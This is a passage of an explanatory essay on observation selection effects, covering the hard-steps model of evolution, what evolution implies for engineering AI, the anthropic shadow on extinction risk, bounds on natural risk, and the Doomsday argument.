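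This is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Once we condition on success, the dates of n hard steps have the same distribution as n points chosen at random from the habitable period, so any other process that scattered the transitions across Earth's history would leave a similar record.

Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of civilisations spreading through space, so something on the way to that stage must be very improbable. That could be a requirement a planet has only one chance to meet, such as the right initial composition, rather than a hard step. In the general model of *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, such a requirement adds nothing to the exponent n and so does not affect the timing. Mills and colleagues have shown that Carter dismissed the short typical time too quickly, but an absence of hard steps would not make intelligence common.

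### An estimate of the odds

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, reach the opposite conclusion to Mills and colleagues. They choose a set of transitions and use the fossil dates to estimate how long each would typically take, instead of assuming that the steps are hard and counting them. Their prior for each of these times gives equal weight to every order of magnitude from a few minutes (about the time bacteria take to divide) to 10¹⁹ years. They correct the likelihood for selection by dividing it by the probability that all the transitions happen while Earth is habitable.

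In one version of the analysis, the transitions are the origins of life, complex cells and intelligence. Before taking their dates into account, there is a 27% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a 1% chance of producing intelligence while it remains habitable. With the dates included, that probability falls to 0.2%, and there is a 94% probability that the chance is below one in a trillion.

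The second figure depends heavily on the upper limit of 10¹⁹ years. Observers would see much the same dates whether a step typically takes a trillion years or a billion times longer, so raising the limit automatically makes intelligence look rarer. To get even a 10% probability that a planet like Earth has more than a one in ten chance of producing intelligence, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would have to lower the limit to about 40 billion years, which they consider unrealistic. Nobody can currently justify a limit that low or any particular higher one, so the trillion-to-one odds depend more on the choice of prior than on the fossil evidence.

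They also tested a version of the oxygen explanation, in which the last two transitions were impossible until oxygen levels rose. This made the dates fit fast transitions better, but more than 60% of the posterior probability was still on chances below one in a trillion. So a late start does not prove that the transitions were easy. Adopting SIA reverses their result.

Astronomers can test one prediction of the model by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. A typical red dwarf lasts about a trillion years, or 200 times as long as Earth's habitable period. The chance of completing n hard steps grows as the nth power of the time available, so with two steps, a planet around a red dwarf would be 40,000 times as likely as Earth to produce intelligence if conditions were otherwise equal. Almost all observers would then live around red dwarfs, but we do not. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues infer that these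 planets are far less suitable for complex life than Earth. If astronomers find that they are just as suitable, the case for hard steps will be much weaker.

### What evolution could tell engineers

Writers on AI have used the evolution of intelligence to argue that engineers could produce it too. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the problem to flight, which birds and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom set out the reasoning in four premises:

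1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Observation selection undermines the second premise. Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to the human level, and most planets with life produce intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life produces intelligence. Either way, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors.

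Under SSA, if the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved has a likelihood of 1 on both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds. As with life on Earth, this assumes a large enough universe. Under SIA, the odds shift towards Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis predicts about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Biological evidence that favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make almost no difference. However, SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because that would produce fewer observers who evolved late and saw an empty sky. Anyone who objects to the presumptuous philosopher's reasoning will also object to this shift towards Non-hard Intelligence.

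### Evidence that survives selection

Under SSA, we need evidence not guaranteed by our own existence, such as intelligence in other branches of the animal kingdom. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large brains, good memories and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools, and one called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to retrieve food. Humans could have evolved on a planet where octopuses and crows were stupid, so their abilities are evidence that evolution can produce this much intelligence from a simple nervous system without extraordinary luck.

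Shulman points out that two other explanations remain. The step from the intelligence of a crow or chimpanzee to that of a human may be hard, or the common ancestor may have had an unusually good basis for later brains, which we would find in our own ancestry however rare it was. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins that the animals' common ancestor already had. It is also unclear how much we can learn from the lack of a second species with human-level intelligence, because humans have occupied that niche and may have prevented one from evolving.

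The hard-step model provides separate evidence about the most recent part of our evolution. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last was the appearance of human intelligence. The other six should be scattered at random over the preceding 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them falls in the last 6 million is about 0.8%. Selection therefore cannot have hidden a long series of lucky improvements to the human brain, but it could have hidden one very improbable improvement, or a one-chance step at any stage. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the second premise becomes even more plausible.

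### Re-running evolution, and what happened instead

Engineers might also try to reproduce the evolutionary process on computers. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom used the number of neurons in the animal world to estimate how much computing power this would take. They assumed 10¹⁹ insects with 10⁵ neurons each, then multiplied by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that a computer would need between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) to simulate these neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. Japan's K computer, which they used for comparison, managed 10¹⁶. Their stated inputs seem to give about 10³⁴ for the lower end of the range, but this does not affect the conclusion.

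Supercomputers have since passed 10¹⁸ FLOPS. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ lower-precision operations per second, reaches 10²⁰, which is eleven orders of magnitude below the bottom of the published range. Selecting directly for intelligence would avoid much of evolution's waste, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would reduce the computation needed by five orders of magnitude or 25. If Hard Intelligence is true, engineers might also have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one.

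AI developers instead trained their systems largely on text, images and computer code that people had made. By late 2026 such systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They show directly that engineers can build machines with many human intellectual abilities, using far less computing power than re-running evolution would need. This evidence has no selection effect to correct for, because people would still have existed to observe the outcome if the engineers had failed.

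The success of these systems is much weaker evidence about how easily intelligence evolves. They learned from the work of a species that was already intelligent, and engineers would have that work whether humans were a typical product of evolution or a one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ accident. The likelihood of success is therefore similar on both hypotheses. Hard Intelligence also implies that workable designs are rare, so it may be slight evidence against it that developers have found fairly simple learning methods that keep improving with more data and computing power. But it is hard to separate the contribution of the methods from that of the human data. A simulated evolution that reached human-level intelligence without using human data or a human-designed brain would be far better evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

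## What our survival so far says about extinction risk

Our existence depended on certain evolutionary steps, and also on no asteroid, supervolcano or other disaster wiping out our ancestors. Every species that examines its own past therefore finds that it has survived, whether its planet is safe or dangerous.

Suppose the risk of human extinction is either 1% or 50% per century, and humanity has faced this risk for 20 centuries. The probability of surviving that long is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, at the lower risk and 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, at the higher. If our survival is ordinary evidence, it favours the lower risk by about 860,000 to 1. If it is entirely a selection condition, as Carter took life on Earth to be, its probability is 1 at both levels of risk, so it does not change the odds.

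*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes two ways of studying a diet. In one, a researcher looks for ten centenarians who follow the diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found some centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. In the other, the researcher picks ten young people who follow the diet at random, and all ten live to 100, which would be good evidence for it.

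For the past 20 centuries, our situation is closer to the random sample. People were alive at the start whether the extinction risk was 1% or 50% per century. They could have worked out that humanity would probably survive to the present at 1% and almost certainly would not at 50%. Humanity did survive, so we should favour the lower risk. The argument is weaker for disasters that would have struck before there were any people, because nobody was there at the start to make the prediction.

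### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that the Earth's record makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. In their simplest model, a disaster strikes in a given period with probability P, and humanity survives it with probability Q. There are three possible histories: no disaster (probability 1 − P), a disaster with survivors (PQ) and a disaster without survivors (P − PQ). Only the first two leave anyone to look back, so

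P(a disaster in our past | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of a volcanic eruption as large as Toba's, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. Survivors would find an eruption in their past only 9% of the time, so the true probability is 5.5 times an estimate based on their history. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival, Q, approaches zero. They conclude that we should place no confidence in historical estimates of the probability of events that would certainly have killed everyone.

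The effect can hide only disasters that usually leave no observers. If humanity had a 90% chance of surviving the eruption, survivors would find one in their past 47% of the time, which is close to the true 50%. The effect also matters only where scientists estimate a risk mainly from the Earth's record. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and extreme solar flares, but astronomers can check some of these risks using evidence from beyond the Earth. They can search for asteroids with telescopes and count stellar explosions in other galaxies. They use what they know of our part of the galaxy to estimate the risk from passing stars and black holes. The Moon's craters are less useful, because geologists cannot date enough of them and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 4 billion years ago.

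### The case against a correction

The factor of 5.5 describes what survivors who already know P should expect to find. In practice, survivors know what they have found and want to estimate P, and Thomas argues that this changes the answer.

Suppose humanity has survived eleven periods with one disaster, Q is 0.1, and we want to compare P = 1/2 with P = 1/11, the observed frequency. Among species that survive eleven periods, a record of exactly one disaster is about 4 times as common if P is 1/2, which is the effect of the anthropic shadow. But a species is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if P is 1/11. Combining the two ratios, the evidence favours 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

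The algebra shows why this happens. The probability of surviving n periods with k disasters is proportional to

(PQ)ᵏ × (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = Qᵏ × Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Qᵏ is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when we compare those values. The remaining likelihood is the same as for a coin that has landed heads k times in n tosses, and with a long enough record the best estimate of P is the observed frequency.

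This calculation counts survival as evidence, which is the point in dispute. Thomas defends it by imagining Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so their survival is ordinary evidence for her. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything she knows about its history. The only relevant difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Neither fact is more likely at one rate of eruptions than at another, so Jack and Jill should reach the same estimate of that rate.

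This argument is strong, but it assumes that people who know who they are should match their beliefs to the known chances, which Thomas acknowledges is contentious. Under SSA, learning which person you are can favour hypotheses with fewer people, which may conflict with the known chances. Thomas's reasoning also seems to imply that life on Earth is evidence that life arises easily, which Whitmire holds and Carter denies.

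For recent dangers, we can reject the anthropic shadow without settling that dispute. In the blog post *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor considers whether surviving the Cold War is evidence about the risk of nuclear extinction. Suppose the war had either a 99% or a 10% chance of killing everyone, with equal priors. On the only inhabited planet, a billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Under SSA, the probability of finding yourself after the war is 0.01 × 1/2 if the risk was 99% and 0.9 × 1/2 if it was 10%, which favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. SIA gives the same answer because every history in which humanity survives has the same population.

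A commenter on the post shows that the anthropic shadow can return if the reference class is narrowed. Imagine 100 inhabited planets, each with its own cold war, of which one survives at the high risk and 90 at the low risk. If everyone is in the reference class, the share of people living after the war is 1/101 at the high risk and 90/190 at the low risk, so SSA still favours the low risk by about 48 to 1. If the class contains only people who live after the war, the likelihood is 1 at both risks and the odds stay even. Anyone who chose that class would learn nothing from surviving this cold war but could learn a great deal from surviving the next one, which seems arbitrary.

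The anthropic shadow argument is stronger for the time before people existed, because there were no earlier observers to include in the reference class. In a large enough universe, there are observers whether or not sterilising disasters are rare, and all of them live on planets that escaped. Under SSA, our planet's escape is therefore no evidence that such disasters are rare, but under SIA it is, because safer planets produce more observers. SSA and SIA disagree in the same way about the origin of life.

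Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's argument that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if such a war were very likely, most people born after the invention of nuclear weapons might live after one. We do not live after a nuclear war, and the anthropic shadow cannot explain why.

### Two bounds on natural risks

Even if we accept the anthropic shadow, we can look for evidence it doesn't distort. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) used the date at which the Earth formed. Their main concern was vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a lower energy state and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. We could never see this happen in another region, because the bubble would reach us at the same time as its light.

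If such events happen on average once in a time τ, a region of space escapes them for a time t with probability e^(−t/τ). When τ is short, few regions survive long enough to form planets late in the universe's history, so most observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom compared this date with a model of when habitable planets form, and excluded any τ below 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence and below 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Their result doesn't depend on how long intelligence takes to evolve, because that delay reduces the number of observers by the same factor for early and late planets.

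In reply, Kent (2005) pointed out in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the method works only for events that can stop a planet from forming. If a danger, such as an asteroid impact, begins only after a planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive long enough to produce observers, so we can learn nothing about the danger from when the Earth formed. Kent is right, but his objection does not apply to vacuum decay. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank him for spotting loopholes and treat other dangers differently. For example, they note that none of the Sun's other planets has collapsed into a black hole in 4.6 billion years.

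Tegmark and Bostrom also used their result to estimate the risk that a particle accelerator might trigger a catastrophe. Cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, and they estimated that these happen at least 1,000 times as often as collisions in accelerators. They therefore put the annual risk from accelerators below one in a trillion. Kent replied that, on the most cautious assumptions, natural collisions are only 10 times as frequent, which would raise the limit to one in ten billion.

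Thomas thinks the argument doesn't need to use the Earth's age. If we count the full 13.7 billion years without vacuum decay as evidence, the 95% limit on τ is about 4.5 billion years. This is less than twice the limit Tegmark and Bostrom found, so the disagreement about the anthropic shadow makes little difference for vacuum decay.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, set an upper limit on the combined risk of extinction from all natural causes, including unidentified ones. If the annual rate of extinction is μ, a species survives t years with probability e^(−μt). They used fossils to date the start of *Homo sapiens* to about 200,000 years ago, and asked how high μ could be before our survival became very surprising. The table gives the annual risks that would make our survival a tenth, or a millionth, as likely as it would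 be if the risk were negligible. The last row allows for a selection effect.

| Period survived | A tenth as likely | A millionth as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| 2 million years (the genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
| 200,000 years, corrected for selection | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 12,000 |

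These figures compare likelihoods and are not posterior probabilities, so someone with a strong enough prior for a high risk could still believe the risk is high.

Humans needed time to develop language, writing and science before they could study their own past, which may create a selection effect. The corrected row assumes that this development depended on a single lucky step, however improbable. The correction is small for the same reason that the hard locks in Hanson's example all opened in similar times. If species typically die out within 1,000 years, the few that become scientific do so within about 1,000 years, even if the step would otherwise take a million years, so observers whose species had survived for 200,000 years would still be extremely rare.

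The bound fails if developing science takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, since every observer would then have a long past whatever the extinction risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. At an annual risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e⁻²⁰, or about one in 485 million (they give one in 200 million). For a fixed timetable to explain our long past, observers would have to be even less likely than that to appear early. But some Africans were making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour was widespread in Europe. This gap makes a fixed timetable hard to believe, although making art is not the same as doing science.

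Thomas would drop the correction, because we know both that humanity has survived and that it has become scientific by now. The probability of both is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that a surviving species is scientific by this date. That chance does not depend on μ, so it cancels, and the original bounds hold even in the fixed-time model.

The most convincing support comes from species whose fate had little effect on ours. Even the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million years for each species, well within the bounds for *Homo sapiens*. The fossil record also suggests that the typical species of human or close relative lasted at least 620,000 years. Humans don't seem to have come close to extinction when Toba erupted, either. People in South Africa thrived through the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population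 collapse at the time.

### Risks without a track record

Neither bound covers dangers that people have created recently, such as nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or advanced AI. We learn almost nothing about how dangerous a technology is from having survived 200,000 years without it. Surviving a short time with it is also weak evidence. Humanity is only about three times as likely to survive ten years if the annual risk of extinction is negligible as it is if the risk is 10%, and even this comparison assumes that the risk stays constant while the technology changes.

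The limits on natural risk can still be useful for comparison. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two. If only one nuclear war in 1,000 would kill everyone, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. Anyone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made natural disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be.

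### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument is based on our position in the order of human births, and it would apply even if humanity had never faced danger. Carter devised it but did not publish it, and Leslie developed it in print from 1989. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live. By Bostrom's figure, about 60 billion had been born by the start of this century. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, the probability of having a particular birth rank near 60 billion is one in 200 billion if the smaller total is correct and one in 200 trillion if the larger is. Our rank therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. In Bostrom's example, from the chapter *The Doomsday Argument* of *Anthropic Bias*, this raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to 98%.

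The same calculation is clearly right for balls in an urn. If an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million, with equal probability, and you draw number 7, you should be 99.999% sure that it holds ten. But before you draw a ball, you don't know which number you will get. Bostrom doubts that we can describe a comparable state in which a person knows everything relevant about the risks to humanity but not their own birth rank. If we can't, someone can accept the urn calculation without having to accept the argument.

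The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a cruder version in 1993. If our birth rank is random, it has a 95% chance of falling in the middle 95% of all human births, so the number still to come should be between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion. Gott's calculation ignores everything else we know. Someone about to blow up Stonehenge, for example, should not use its age to predict how long it will last. Leslie's version avoids this mistake by starting from a prior based on the actual dangers.

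If everyone who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% of them will be right. This answers the objection that an early human could have used the argument and been badly wrong. However, a small total number of humans need not mean early extinction. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument and puts the current risk of global catastrophe above 0.2% a year, or about 18% a century, but accepts that humanity could last much longer if the birth rate fell.

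SIA cancels the shift exactly, as it does in the coin toss with numbered rooms. It favours the larger total by a factor of 1,000, so the smaller total keeps its original probability of 5%. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, defends a reply of this kind on the grounds that a longer-lived human race would give each of us more chances to exist. Accepting SIA also means accepting the presumptuous philosopher's confidence in populous universes.

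*Apocalypse Now?* denies that this escape works once we consider how observers might be spread across the universe. That is hard to reconcile with Neal's result that, when we combine SSA and SIA, the size of the reference class cancels and only the number of observers with our evidence matters. A species of 200 trillion has no more members with our birth rank than a species of 200 billion, so our rank should not favour either.

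Knowledge of other civilisations could also cancel the argument, even without SIA. Bostrom imagines a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each. Almost everyone lives in a large civilisation, so before you consider your birth rank, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that human civilisation is a large one. Your early rank then shifts the odds back to even. If we do not know how many civilisations are small, the argument gives us reason to think that more of them are small, and so that ours may be too.

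Anyone who accepts SSA but not SIA can still block the argument by choosing a narrower reference class, as Adam and Eve can with the serpent's argument. Leslie thought the choice of class mattered little, because we could adjust the prior to suit it. Bostrom disagrees, and asks us to suppose that the people who know Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. Using them as the reference class gives a different probability of extinction by 2100 than using all humans, although the event and its prior are the same. Bostrom defends the argument against many of its critics, but calls it "inconclusive" in *Papers by Nick Bostrom* because it depends on the reference class in this way.

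In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) rejects the doomsday argument on the principle that we should normally match our beliefs to the known chances, the same principle that makes survival count as evidence. If a fair coin will decide whether humanity ends early, we should think an early end 50% likely, whatever our birth rank.

*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) examines a version of the doomsday argument that starts from our apparent importance. We seem to live at a critical time in history, but before considering the evidence, it is very unlikely that we are among the most important people who will ever exist. This might suggest that few people will come after us. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, but that we still need not accept its conclusion.
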